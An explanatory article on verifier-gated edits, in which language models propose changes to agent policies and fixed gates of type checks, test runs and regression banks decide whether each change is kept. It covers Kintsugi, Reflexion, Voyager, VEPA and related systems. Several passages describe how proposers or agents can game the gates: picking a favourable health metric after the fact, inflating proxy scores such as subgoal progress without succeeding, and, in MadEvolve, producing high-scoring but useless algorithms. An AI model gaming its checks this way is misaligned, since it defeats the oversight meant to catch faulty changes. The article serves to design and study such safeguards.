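# Verifier-gated policy edits: accepting a language model's changes only after type checks, execution and regression tests

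## Background: who proposes a change and who decides

A verifier-gated policy edit is a change to an AI agent's written rules, skills or code that a language model proposes and a fixed testing procedure, called the gate, accepts or rejects. An agent here is a program that pursues a goal over many steps by repeatedly observing its surroundings and choosing an action. Its policy is whatever determines those choices. In many recent systems, much of the policy is stored outside the language model, in files that a model can rewrite between tasks. A rewrite may fix a fault, but it may also break something that used to work. The gate is meant to catch such failures before the change takes effect.

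### Policies that people can read

A large language model holds its knowledge in weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that updating a single fact, such as who currently heads a state, takes retraining or special editing methods, and that these can disturb other abilities. It is also hard to find out why a model acted as it did, because no one place in the weights contains the relevant rule. An explicit policy is separate from the weights and consists of entries that a person can read, change one at a time and restore to an earlier version.

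*Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), for example, runs a household agent in ALFWorld, a simulated home that a program explores through text commands like "open cabinet 1". Each rule in the agent's policy pairs a condition with an action and has a priority. At every step, the agent follows the highest-priority rule whose condition holds. When the task is to heat a cup and put it in a cabinet, named rules have the agent search the places it has not yet visited, take the cup, go to the microwave, heat the cup, carry it to the cabinet, open the cabinet and put the cup inside.

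Without the rule for opening the cabinet, the agent stands in front of the closed door with the cup in hand and repeatedly tries to put it in. Adding a single rule, which Cao and colleagues call OpenGoalRecep, fixes this. Under this rule, the agent opens a container when the task requires putting something away, the agent is holding the object and has reached the right container, and that container can be opened and is closed. Nobody has to retrain a model, and anyone who later wonders why the agent opens cabinets can look up the rule.

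Kintsugi, the system behind this example, stores all of an agent's task knowledge in such a file, called a "knowledge base". Every entry must fit a declared format. A language model proposes changes to the file between runs, and a gate tests each one. After training, the accepted file controls the agent without further calls to a language model.

### Proposer, gate and executor

The proposer is the language model that suggests edits. It reads records of past runs, suggests a cause for what went wrong and writes a change. In Kintsugi the change must be a typed edit, a structured record that specifies an operation (such as adding a rule), a location in the file and the new content. The model does not decide whether the edit is kept. It works in a closed environment where it can write to only two files, the knowledge base under test and its own notes, and can run only one command, which starts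 the verifier.

That decision belongs to the gate, which in Kintsugi consists of two ordinary programs. The applier checks the edit's form and inserts it. The verifier runs the resulting policy on test tasks and compares scores. The third role is the executor, the program that turns the accepted policy into behaviour. Cao and colleagues write it as a function,

$$a_t = E(K, s_t, g),$$

where $K$ is the policy, $s_t$ the state of the world at step $t$, $g$ the goal and $a_t$ the action. $E$ is deterministic and stays the same throughout, so any improvement has to come from a change to $K$. Many other systems have no such executor. In those, a language model reads the rules or skills and acts on them as it sees fit, and the same policy can produce different behaviour on two runs.

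The model proposes changes but does not decide whether to accept them, because it may diagnose a failure well and still write a faulty rule. Its confidence in the rule is poor evidence of whether the rule works. A rule that fails the checks takes some testing time but leaves the agent unchanged.

The incumbent is the policy now in force, and the candidate is that policy with the proposed edit applied. The gate can run both on a task bank, which is a set of tasks that each have a way to score success. The focused bank holds tasks that exercise the behaviour the edit should repair. The protected bank holds tasks on which the candidate must not do worse than the incumbent. A regression is a task that the incumbent solves and the candidate fails.

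Suppose the proposer had left out of the cabinet rule the condition that the container can be opened, so that the rule applied to anything that is not open. The candidate would now handle closed cabinets and score clearly better on the focused bank. But an agent that follows the first matching rule, when told to put a cup on a table, would keep trying to open the table, a task the incumbent could do. Only a test on tables, which has nothing to do with the original fault, would reveal the damage, so Cao and colleagues protect tasks with non-openable containers when they test the real rule.

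The checks run roughly in order of how much computation they need, starting with the least. The gate checks the form of the edit, applies it, and gives the candidate a smoke test, a short trial run that shows only that it loads and runs. On the focused bank, the candidate must then succeed more often than the incumbent, or equally often while improving on another measure of the runs that the designers declared beforehand. The candidate is then tested on the protected bank. If it passes every check, it becomes the new incumbent; if it fails any of them, the old policy stays in force.

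### Gating an edit and gating an action

Builders of agents also use the word "gate" for a check on single actions. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied a simulated airline service desk whose booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's rules forbid. An agent can cancel a non-refundable reservation and report success without any error message appearing. They put small programs in front of the tools that read the proposed call and the current database, then allow or reject the call. One blocks any attempt to change the number of passengers on a booking. With four such checks, an agent running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, succeeded in 42.0% of trials, up from 29.6%.

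An action gate checks a single call in a known state and leaves the policy unchanged, so the agent may attempt a forbidden cancellation again after the gate blocks it. An edit gate uses many trial runs to determine whether a change to the policy is accepted. An accepted edit then affects all later behaviour, including in situations that no test covered. The two gates complement each other because an action gate can still block a bad call that an accepted edit has made more likely, provided someone wrote a rule for that kind of call.

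A system can also refuse an edit for reasons other than task performance. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a 2026 survey, describes a gate that considers whether the source of a memory, skill or rule has the authority to influence future behaviour before making it permanent. A passing remark by one user might work well as a rule and still be refused because that user lacks the authority to set one.

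The airline case uses "policy" in a second sense. In machine learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, like the household agent's list. In everyday and legal use, it is a statement of what is allowed. Language models now propose edits to both kinds, and gates check the edits. *VEPA* (2026) applies the method to guardrails, the filters that permit or block what an agent does. A language model proposes patches to a set of formal rules. A deterministic program then looks for pairs of rules that cover the same event but give opposite verdicts, and re-runs the rules on examples they previously handled correctly. This is easier than testing a household policy, because permission rules can be tested on recorded events, while rules for choosing actions have to be run in an environment. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a framework for agents in commercial use, a new list of allowed and blocked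 requests must meet thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed before it replaces the old one.

*ActGov* (2026) combines both kinds of gate, one on edits to the rules and one on the agent's actions. A language model drafts authorisation rules, which undergo a formal check and review by a human administrator before they take effect. The accepted rules then determine, call by call, what the agent may do.

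### From proofs to test suites

The idea that changes to a program's own code should be justified before they are made is older than language models. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving part and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of future rewards. It generates possible rewrites paired with possible proofs until it finds a proof that making a rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is and continuing to search, which could lead to a better rewrite later.

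No test suite offers a guarantee that strong. But the machine must pass over every improvement it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak, because of Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, or because time runs out. For an agent in a messy environment, that may be nearly every improvement. Later work has relaxed the requirement. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), for example, replaces the proof with a statistical test. Schmidhuber's machine can also rewrite its own proof searcher, whereas in today's agents the proposer normally cannot edit the gates.

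Software engineers settled for tests much earlier. NASA's software handbook defines regression testing as systematically re-testing software after a change to make sure that the change has not introduced new defects or broken existing functions. Automatic program repair used such tests to decide whether to accept changes that no human wrote. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) generated variants of a faulty program by deleting, inserting and swapping statements. It kept a variant only if it passed a "negative" test that the original failed and all the "positive" tests that the original passed.

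Their small example shows why both kinds of test are necessary. A program for the greatest common divisor prints the right answer for 0 and 55 and then loops forever. One variant prints the second number and stops. It passes the test that the original failed, but it gives 1029 as the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 1029, where the answer is 21. A positive test on that pair rules it out. The variant that passes every test adds one exit statement in the right place. Here the negative test serves as a focused bank and the positive tests as a protected bank. The method repaired ten C programs with 63,000 lines in total, but *Program Repair* (2022), a survey of the field, explains that a patch can pass every test and still be wrong.

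### Reflexion and Voyager

The first well-known language model agents to revise their own instructions adopted only part of this discipline. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the record and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The agent keeps at most three of these reflections in memory and reads them before it tries again.

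The evaluator differs from task to task. For factual questions, it compares the answer with the correct one. In one version for ALFWorld, a heuristic makes the agent stop and reflect if it has repeated the same action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or has taken more than 30 actions. For programming, the model writes up to six unit tests and runs its solution against them. The evaluator checks only the attempt, so the model's note enters memory unchecked as soon as it is written.

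In one published example, an agent stored unhelpful advice in its memory. It had to examine a mug with a desk lamp and failed. Its reflection concluded that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt the agent went to desk 1, picked up the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded. The lamp's location helped, but the advice about order was irrelevant, since the agent again took the mug first. A poor note does limited harm here because the agent keeps few notes and uses them for further attempts at the same task. The agent still completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over repeated trials. A poor note does more harm in a permanent collection that serves every future task.

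The programming experiments give an early hint that checks improve results. On 50 hard problems in the language Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With reflection and self-written tests it solved 68%, but with reflection and no tests it solved only 52%, because the agent kept revising programs that were already correct. The agent was revising single answers rather than a lasting policy, but the danger is the same. Self-written tests can also let wrong programs through. On one set of Python problems, 16.3% of the solutions that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on another, and on the first set Shinn and colleagues' agent scored slightly below GPT-4 alone.

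*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to gating changes. Its agent plays the computer game Minecraft and builds a library of skills, which are short programs for tasks such as crafting a stone shovel. GPT-4 writes a program, the game runs it, and GPT-4 revises it using error messages and game feedback, for up to four rounds. A second instance of GPT-4 acts as critic, judging from the agent's state whether the program achieved the task. The program enters the library only if the critic judges that it did. For each new task, the agent retrieves the five most relevant skills from the library.

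A Voyager skill has to run and, in the critic's judgement, succeed once at the task that prompted it. Without the critic, the number of distinct items the agent discovered fell by 73%. The critic sometimes made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string in the inventory as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. Voyager has no protected bank, so it doesn't re-run the tasks the agent could already do when it adds a new skill. The old programs stay unchanged, which removes the most obvious way to break them, but a new skill can still displace a better one among the five retrieved, and later skills may build on its flaws.

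*SKILL.nb* (2026) presents a gated system for agent workflows. It criticises earlier self-evolving agents for typically appending lessons and skills without strict gating, so that one wrong update can silently corrupt later behaviour. This criticism applies fully to Reflexion's notes and partly to Voyager's skills. *SKILL.nb* admits an update only after offline verification and deterministic checks. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) also adds a gate for agents that accumulate skills, requiring each new skill to pass a format check, a replay and a content check before the agent can use it.

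## Checking the form of an edit and whether it runs

Before the gate runs a candidate, a program can check the proposed edit for simple mistakes, such as a misspelt rule name, a missing field or a reference to an undefined test. In Kintsugi, a full run through the ALFWorld test games takes 134 episodes of up to 50 steps each, so catching these mistakes first saves time. The early checks also make later failures easier to interpret, because if a candidate loads and runs but fails its tasks, the fault is probably in the idea behind the edit.

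### What an edit record contains

Cao and colleagues define a typed edit as a record with seven fields:

$$\Delta = (\text{layer}, \text{key}, \text{op}, \text{payload}, \text{evidence}, \text{metric}, \text{regression set}).$$

The layer is the part of the knowledge base being changed, and the key identifies the entry within that part. The operation, or op, is the kind of change, such as adding a rule or moving a threshold, and the payload is the new content. In the repair for the closed cabinet, the layer is the one that holds decision rules, the key is OpenGoalRecep, the operation adds a rule, and the payload is that rule.

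The remaining fields connect the edit to its tests. The evidence field points to the runs that prompted the edit, here episodes in which the agent stood at a closed container holding the object. The metric is what the edit should improve, here the success rate at putting things into closed containers. The regression set lists what must keep working: containers that are already open, surfaces that do not open, and fetching objects. Because these fields are part of the proposal, the model has some influence over which tests apply to its edit, but not over how the verifier scores them.

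The address refers to the knowledge base's fixed structure, which has a source layer, S0, that describes the agent's inputs, and eight layers of task knowledge that the proposer can edit.

| Layer | What it holds | Example from ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| S0 Source | Where the agent's information comes from | The game's text and its list of allowed commands |
| L0 Grounding | Facts extracted from that source | Which container the agent is at and what it is holding |
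| L1 Predicates | True-or-false tests on those facts | Whether the agent is at the right container |
| L2 Ontology | Types of object and their uses | Cabinets open; microwaves heat |
| L3 Operators | What an action requires and what it changes | Putting an object away requires holding it |
| L4 Policy schemas | Rules that choose the next action | OpenGoalRecep |
| L5 Monitors and recovery | Signs of failure and responses to them | Falling back on an allowed command |
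| L6 Experience | Past edits, accepted or rejected, with their test results | The log entry for OpenGoalRecep |
| L7 Goals | The steps that make up a type of task | Find, take, heat, put away |

Each layer allows only certain repair operations, so the proposer limits its choice of repair when it assigns a failure to a layer. The operations come from a fixed list that includes `add_predicate`, `modify_threshold`, `add_rule`, `modify_rule_guard` (which changes a rule's condition) and `add_monitor`.

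The closed list of operations makes thorough checking possible. For each operation, the designers specify in advance which fields the payload needs and what it may refer to. A new predicate must take arguments that exist among the grounded facts, a new rule needs an explicit priority, and a new recovery rule must name its trigger, the thing it repairs and the tasks to protect. Checking an edit then only requires lookups. Nobody can write such a list for arbitrary code. A program can confirm that the code parses, but no general procedure can determine what every possible piece of code will do when it runs.

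### The cabinet repair, check by check

The part of the edit that changes the file is a smaller record, which Cao and colleagues call a KBDiff. For the cabinet it contains the following:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Operation | `add_rule` |
| Path | `procedural.rules` |
| Rule name | `OpenGoalRecep` |
| Condition | All of `task_uses_deposit`, `ready_to_deposit`, `at_goal_recep` and `current_openable_closed` |
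| Action | `OPEN` |
| Rationale | The agent cannot put anything into a container until it is open |
| Expected effect | More successes with closed containers, no change with surfaces that do not open |

This published example is simplified. The applier also requires a priority for each new rule, or an instruction on where to insert it.

The applier confirms that `add_rule` is on the closed list and that layer L4 admits it. It checks that the path `procedural.rules` exists in the file, which is where the executor reads its rules. It checks that the payload has a name, a priority, a condition and an action, and that the record includes a rationale and an expected effect. Finally, it resolves the references. Each of the four predicates in the condition must exist in L1 or be a declared helper test, and `OPEN` must correspond to a skill that can produce a game command such as "open cabinet 1".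 If all these checks pass, the applier inserts the rule into an in-memory copy of the knowledge base. It returns the new text of the file and a log entry that shows the passage before and after the change.

In mathematical terms the applier is a function

$$\text{Apply}: \mathcal{K} \times \mathcal{D} \to \mathcal{K} \cup \{\bot\},$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of well-formed knowledge bases, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of typed edits, and $\bot$ a rejection before any game has started.

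Suppose the proposer had written the path as `procedural.rule`, without the final "s". The operation would be valid, but the path lookup would fail and the applier would stop. A more lenient program might have created a new section with that name. The executor would never read that section, so the rule would have no effect.

Suppose the path is correct but the last predicate in the condition is `cabinet_is_shut`. The record has all its parts and a human reader would understand the name, but at the reference check the applier finds no such predicate in L1 and rejects the edit. In both cases the error message goes back to the proposer, which can submit a corrected record.

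A well-formed rule can still be wrong. The overbroad cabinet rule, which makes the agent try to open tables, passes all these checks because every name in it refers to something that exists, so the error shows up only when the agent runs.

### The smoke test

Kintsugi next plays a small number of episodes with the candidate. The verifier first reloads every program module that depends on the knowledge base. Otherwise, the running program might still have the old rules in memory, a fault known as a stale cache. The gate would then be comparing the incumbent with itself, and any edit, harmful or useful, would appear to have no effect.

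During the episodes, the verifier records which rules fired, how many steps the agent took, how often it issued an inadmissible command (not allowed by the game at that moment), and a short trace of each failure. The run exposes any rule that calls a nonexistent skill. A faulty link between a rule and a skill shows up as an inadmissible command, for instance if `OPEN` produced "open cabinet" when the required command is "open cabinet 1". Such commands do not necessarily stop a candidate, because the executor can fall back on an allowed command. The rule that tries to open tables could therefore pass a smoke test with a few wasted moves.

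Passing these checks is not evidence that an edit improves the policy. Cao and colleagues started from an empty scaffold that could read the game's text and issue commands, but it won none of the 134 games. A handful of test episodes may also never trigger the new rule. If none of them involves a closed container, for example, OpenGoalRecep never fires and goes untested.

Some parts of the policy have little visible effect in ordinary play. Cao and colleagues took a finished policy that won 120 of 120 games and deleted one layer at a time. With all the L4 rules removed except a fallback that just looks around, it won none. Without the L3 operators, it still won all 120 but failed all 11 items of a separate test on the effects of actions, which it had previously passed in full. A faulty operator could therefore go unnoticed through many ordinary episodes, and a check on its form may be the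 first thing to catch it.

*PACE* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures on how many unhelpful edits pass a check that only tests whether code runs. In its system, a small language model improves the agent it powers. The model first refines its own prompts and, when that stops helping, proposes changes to the Python code that queries it and reads its answers. Across four benchmarks, two models with 4 and 9 billion parameters proposed 306 such code changes. Of these, 35 did not run. Another 84 ran but failed a comparison with the existing code on sample questions, and 80 of those brought no gain or made the results worse. In one case, the model turned a working procedure into a verification step and left out information the task required. The code ran without errors, but accuracy fell.

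A gate that checked only whether the code runs would have missed about 70% of the edits that this one rejected. Only 8% of the larger model's edits failed to run, compared with 16% of the smaller model's. But among the edits that did run, the two models failed the comparison at similar rates, 30% and 32%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the figures are consistent with the idea that better programming ability reduces the errors a smoke test can find much more than it reduces other errors.

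### Finding rules that contradict each other

In Kintsugi, two rules can apply at once, and their priorities determine which one the agent follows, so the applier doesn't need to reject overlapping rules. But a new rule with a high priority can keep an older one from ever firing, and nobody will notice until a test depends on the older rule.

The guardrail system *VEPA* has no priorities, so its verifier has to rule out contradictions. It can do this for every event that the rule language can describe because the language is small. An event is a record with eight parts: the actor, the action, the data, the recipient, the purpose, the authorisation, the context and the tool. Each part has one or more fields, and each field takes its value from a fixed list. A condition can only require that a field's value is in a given set or outside it. A rule joins conditions with "and" and attaches a verdict.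 For example, one rule refuses an action if the data are confidential and the recipient is external.

For a rule $r$ and a field $f$, let $V_f(r)$ be the set of values that the rule accepts, which is the whole list if the rule does not mention the field. Since every condition concerns a single field, two rules $r$ and $r'$ cover a common event exactly when

$$V_f(r) \cap V_f(r') \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every field } f.$$

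Suppose the proposer adds a rule that allows any authorised message. An authorised message that carries confidential data to an external recipient matches both rules, which give opposite verdicts. The verifier rejects the candidate and returns the conflicting pair so that the proposer can avoid repeating the mistake. If the proposer limits the new rule to internal recipients, the two rules no longer apply to any of the same recipients, so they don't conflict.

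The proposer can add, delete or rewrite a rule, split a broad rule into narrower ones, or merge several rules with the same verdict. The verifier tests for conflicts and checks that every rule uses only declared fields, permitted operators and listed values. When the designers removed parts of the system one at a time, removing the verifier did the most harm.

A consistent set of rules can still be unsafe. A language model converts each raw event into the typed record and enters "unknown" where it cannot determine a value. The verifier treats "unknown" as an ordinary value, so a rule that allows data whose sensitivity is not in the set {confidential} also allows data of unknown sensitivity, unless "unknown" is added to the set. Such a rule is well formed and may not conflict with any other rule. The language model can also fill in a field incorrectly, and no check on the rules will detect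 that.

### Checks on free-form code

Other systems let the proposer write ordinary code but restrict it. *Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) describes an agent for legal work that learns by revising its tools, written work plans and store of legal reference data. The tools are programs, such as one that compares every figure in a draft with the source documents. New tool code must compile and pass static safety checks, which inspect code without running it. The proposer may add at most one tool file per step, and the file must stay under a size limit and use only Python's standard library. An edit that meets these conditions takes effect only if it also raises the agent's score.

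A compiler cannot check a work plan written in prose, so Geng and Liu check whether the plan's content is general enough. A separate audit receives only the task's title and the plan's text, and rewrites anything specific to one case as general procedure. Otherwise a plan might contain the conclusion from an earlier case, which could raise the agent's score on that case without improving its method and could also expose a client's information.

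Ling and colleagues give their proposer more freedom. It may write any Python as long as the main function takes the agent and the task and returns a result in an agreed form. But it cannot edit or delete the functions that call the language model. The main function cannot use Python's `sleep` command, which would distort measurements of response time, and no edited code may import the logging module, which would interfere with capturing logs. Python's compiler then checks the syntax and reports the line and column of any error. Changes to the prompt or to numerical settings, such as how many answers to sample, must fit a schema, much as in Kintsugi.

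These checks find fewer errors than Kintsugi's applier does. Python will compile a call to a function that does not exist and raise an error only when that line runs, whereas an undefined predicate in a Kintsugi rule fails immediately. Bans on particular commands are also easy to get around, even by accident, because a solver that cannot use `sleep` can waste just as much time in a pointless loop.

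### What a narrow edit language leaves out

Being able to write code, rather than choose from a closed list of operations on rules and thresholds, let the 9-billion-parameter model come up with procedures that its designers had not specified. For multiple-choice questions, it wrote a solver that asks for three answers and returns any that appears at least twice. If all three differ, the solver has the model check the leading one. For tasks with strict formatting instructions, its solver writes three responses, scores each against the instructions and rewrites the best one if it breaks any of them.

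The rules in *VEPA* can handle a new kind of attack if it combines existing fields in a new way. If the attack depends on something the fields do not cover, people have to extend the schema and the verifier first. The rules also cannot express relations over time, so they cannot enforce a limit of two transfers per hour unless a field already records the count.

In one of Kintsugi's robot simulations, the robot had to insert a frame into a stand and hang a tool on it, and it failed in all five runs. The traces showed that the robot needed to turn the frame while keeping it in contact with the stand. It had no reliable skill for this, and a rule can only select and arrange existing skills. An engineer could prototype the movement in Python, but Cao and colleagues would not count that code as learned policy until someone had expressed the behaviour as typed entries and those entries had passed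 the gate.

A narrow language catches more errors before anything runs, but it also rules out some useful changes. How narrow it should be depends on how well the designers can foresee the repairs an agent will need. They can foresee most of them for a household game with a few recurring types of task, but this is much harder when the improvement might be an entirely new way of solving a problem.

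A strict format can also be too hard for a model to write in. With GPT-5.5 as the proposer, Kintsugi started with an empty policy and, after three rounds and 13 added rules, won all 134 ALFWorld games. The older and weaker GPT-4o kept proposing rules that were malformed or too narrow, and never produced a working policy. Cao and colleagues then gave it a public schema contract, which described the task types, the available commands and the high-level schemas that the executor can carry out. The contract did not reveal where objects were or how to win any particular game. With the contract, GPT-4o proposed ten edits, six describing task types and four describing policies. The applier accepted all ten, and the finished policy won all 134 games.

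A schema, then, seems to matter as much for guiding a weak proposer as for filtering its edits, because a gate that only rejects edits cannot make a model produce valid ones. But the contract also made GPT-4o's task easier. The executor translated high-level schemas into actions, so GPT-4o no longer had to write low-level rules, and its final policy contained none. Some of the knowledge behind the perfect score therefore came from the people who wrote the executor and the contract.

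## Testing the targeted behaviour, including trajectory health

A candidate policy that loads and runs must still do better than the current one. Kintsugi measures this mainly by task success, but it can accept a tie if the runs improved in another way, such as having fewer wasted moves. Accepting ties lets in useful edits before they increase task success, but it can also let in edits that never lead to an increase.

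### The acceptance rule

Let $K$ be the incumbent and $K'$ the candidate that the applier returns, with $\bot$ again standing for an edit that failed the applier's checks. $T$ is the focused bank and $P$ the protected bank. $M_B(K)$ is the share of tasks in bank $B$ that policy $K$ completes. $H_T(K)$ is a trajectory-health metric, a measure of how the runs on the focused bank went, arranged so that higher is better. A count of invalid actions therefore enters with a minus sign. Cao and colleagues accept the candidate exactly when

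$$K' \neq \bot, \qquad M_P(K') \geq M_P(K),$$

$$\text{and either } M_T(K') > M_T(K) \text{ or } \big(M_T(K') = M_T(K) \text{ and } H_T(K') > H_T(K)\big).$$

The edit must type-check, and success on the protected bank must not fall. On the focused bank, success must rise, or stay exactly equal while the health metric rises. If the edit has no declared health metric, success on the focused bank must rise.

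The following table illustrates the rule with invented numbers. The declared health metric is the average number of steps per solved task, where fewer is better.

| Policy | Focused tasks solved (of 10) | Steps per solved task | Protected tasks solved (of 20) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 6 | 30 | 20 | |
| Candidate A | 8 | 33 | 20 | Accept: focused success rises |
| Candidate B | 6 | 24 | 20 | Accept: success ties and runs are shorter |
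| Candidate C | 5 | 18 | 20 | Reject: focused success falls |
| Candidate D | 9 | 22 | 19 | Reject: protected success falls |

The gate considers trajectory health only when focused success is tied. Candidate A passes even though it is slower than the incumbent. Candidate C is the fastest of all but fails, because saving steps does not make up for losing a task. Candidate D solves 28 tasks in total, compared with the incumbent's 26, but the gate rejects it because it breaks one protected task.

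Because $M_T$ is a total, two policies can tie on it while solving different tasks. Suppose candidate B fails a task that the incumbent solved in 50 steps, but solves a new one in 14. The average over six solved tasks would fall from 30 steps to 24, even if the other five tasks took as many steps as before. Comparing steps only on tasks that both policies solve would prevent this.

An edit can fix one case and break another. In a simulated task where a robot fits nuts onto pegs, one proposed edit always handled the square nut first. It solved one starting arrangement but broke another, so Cao and colleagues rejected it. They accepted a later edit that chose the order according to the scene and solved all five arrangements in its test.

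### Choosing tasks from the failure

The focused bank comes from the failure that prompted the edit. In Kintsugi, the expected effect written in the edit record determines which tasks go into the bank. The rule for opening cabinets runs on tasks that end at a closed container, and a rule for using kitchen appliances runs on tasks that involve cleaning, heating or cooling something.

A general sample of tasks could easily miss the effect of a targeted edit. Of the 134 ALFWorld test games, 18 require the agent to examine an object under a lamp. Ten games drawn at random would include no lamp game about 22% of the time, and even a perfect fix to the agent's lamp behaviour would then not change the results.

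Unrelated easy tasks can also let a useless edit pass. If both policies solve every task in the bank, their success rates tie and the decision depends on the health metric. An edit that happens to save a step on those tasks would then pass without repairing anything.

In *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of test tasks matters. In their system, a language model revises an agent's harness (the instructions, tools and supporting code through which the agent's underlying model works). The language model picks at least five test tasks for each edit. Some are linked to the runs that prompted the edit, others have related goals or tools, and some are meant to reveal damage.

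Xu and colleagues also replaced the tasks chosen for each edit with batches of ten tasks, either fixed or drawn at random, and left the rest of the gate unchanged. With either kind of batch, the final harness scored the same on held-out tasks as the unedited one: 75.0% on retail customer service, 20.9% on banking and 37.5% on database queries. With tasks chosen for each edit, the scores rose to 85.0%, 25.4% and 45.8%. This comparison used one coding agent and one underlying model. The gate also relied on a model's interpretation of the runs, and irrelevant tasks may have made that interpretation less accurate as well as diluting the scores.

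Choosing tasks in this way works only if the failure recurs. Several of the database questions asked for a largest or smallest value and depended on the same decision about how to write the query, so one edit could help with all of them. The tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line problems, had little in common. Xu and colleagues tested a broad rule there, and it fixed nothing and caused a regression.

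The simplest focused bank contains only the tasks that motivated the edit. *EVISKILL* (2026) assesses individual skill edits this way. But a rule for household tasks that mentions "cabinet 1" could pass such a test and fail at every other cabinet. Adding similar tasks that the proposer has not seen makes such mistakes easier to catch.

Since the proposer makes each edit for a purpose, it can help choose the tasks, but its forecasts are incomplete. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model list the tasks it expected each round of edits to a coding agent to fix. Over nine rounds on 89 tasks, an average of 33.7% of the listed tasks were fixed, and the lists contained 51.4% of all the tasks that were fixed. Random lists would have scored 6.5% and 10.6%. A task bank built only from these forecasts would therefore miss about half of the fixed tasks. The model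 was much worse at predicting damage, listing only 11.1% of the tasks that the edits broke.

### What counts as a healthier run

Cao and colleagues give five examples of health metrics. Each can improve without the policy getting better.

| Metric | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid actions | Commands that the environment refuses | The agent issues harmless commands, such as "look", instead |
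| Steps | The length of successful runs | The agent solves an easier set of tasks |
| Recovery steps | Moves spent getting out of trouble | A recovery rule no longer fires when the agent needs it |
| Subgoal progress | The share of required stages completed | The agent never completes the last stage |
| Distance to goal | How far an object or the agent is from where it must be | The agent gets close and stays there |

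Subgoal progress needs a fixed list of stages. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, defines it for each run as

$$\frac{|G^+|}{|G|},$$

where $G$ is the set of required subgoals and $G^+$ the subset that the agent completed. The designers fix $G$ before the run, even if the agent receives some of its instructions later. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) gives the example of a robot that stacks bowls in six steps. If it completes four and fails at the fifth, its progress is 4/6, or about 0.67, although it has not succeeded.

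*HeLM* (2026) tested robots on tasks that require memory and scored them by the number of subtasks they completed, regardless of whether they followed the required order or stopped when they had finished. When the paper counted only fully correct runs, the comparison systems' scores fell to almost zero on most tasks.

Distance to the target can be just as misleading. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) includes a task in which an agent has to find a target and sit on it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came within 20 centimetres and tried to sit in seven of eight episodes, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in five, but neither model succeeded in any episode.

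The designers must declare the metric before the test because otherwise almost any edit could find one that favours it. Suppose an edit has no real effect, and each of the five metrics is equally likely to look better or worse, independently of the others. The chance that at least one looks better is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{31}{32},$$

or about 97%. Real metrics are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but the temptation is the same. Kintsugi's edit record has a field for the metric, which commits the proposer before any results exist.

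A metric declared early can still be a poor one. *MadEvolve* (2026) used a language model to improve algorithms that reconstruct a faint pattern in the distribution of galaxies. The score averaged accuracy equally over all distance scales. The model's algorithms gained a little accuracy at small scales but lost a great deal at large ones, where most of the useful signal lies. The model produced high-scoring but scientifically useless algorithms until the researchers changed the score.

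The metric also needs to stay the same from one edit to the next. Suppose one edit saves steps but adds invalid actions, and the next removes the invalid actions but adds the steps back. If the declared metric for each edit is the one it improves, both can pass while success stays the same, and the agent ends up where it started. Kintsugi's acceptance rule does not prevent this.

### Nine edits that won no games

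The best evidence for accepting edits that only tie with the current policy is the run in which GPT-4o, the weaker of Kintsugi's two proposers, built an ALFWorld policy with the help of a public schema contract. Cao and colleagues recorded every proposal in that run. The policy won none of 134 games at the start and still none after nine accepted edits, but it won all 134 after the tenth.

The six task descriptions came first, and a description does not improve success until the executor also has a policy for carrying it out. A gate that required higher success would therefore have rejected all of the first nine edits. This gate counted each one as an improvement in health because it filled a gap that the verifier had identified between the knowledge base and the contract.

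Cao and colleagues ran 1,474 episodes, which is eleven passes through the 134 games, enough for one at the start and one after each edit. The protected bank could do little during most of this testing because the policy was winning no games and so had no successes to protect.

The result is weaker evidence for health metrics in general, because it concerns a count of parts missing from the policy file rather than measures of the agent's behaviour, such as steps and invalid actions. Each gap filled was also known to be progress towards a working policy, because the contract listed in advance what a complete policy needed, and few projects have such a list.

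A proposer can also get past a plateau by making several changes at once. When GPT-5.5 built its policy from scratch, its first round added eight rules and took the agent from no wins to 41. The gain was large enough to justify the whole round, although the score alone could not show which rules were necessary.

Other gates reject ties. *SkillSpec* (2026), which improves written skills, replaces the current version in the second phase of its training only if the candidate is strictly more accurate. This rule blocks edits that do nothing, but it would also have blocked the first nine GPT-4o edits.

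*Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) describes a system for customer conversations. In one version, a model predicts whether a user's problem has been solved. An edit that leaves prediction accuracy unchanged can still pass if it improves a second score, which penalises wrongly declaring a user satisfied more heavily than the opposite mistake. The order of priority is the same as in Kintsugi, but the second score here measures mistakes that matter to the business even if accuracy never rises.

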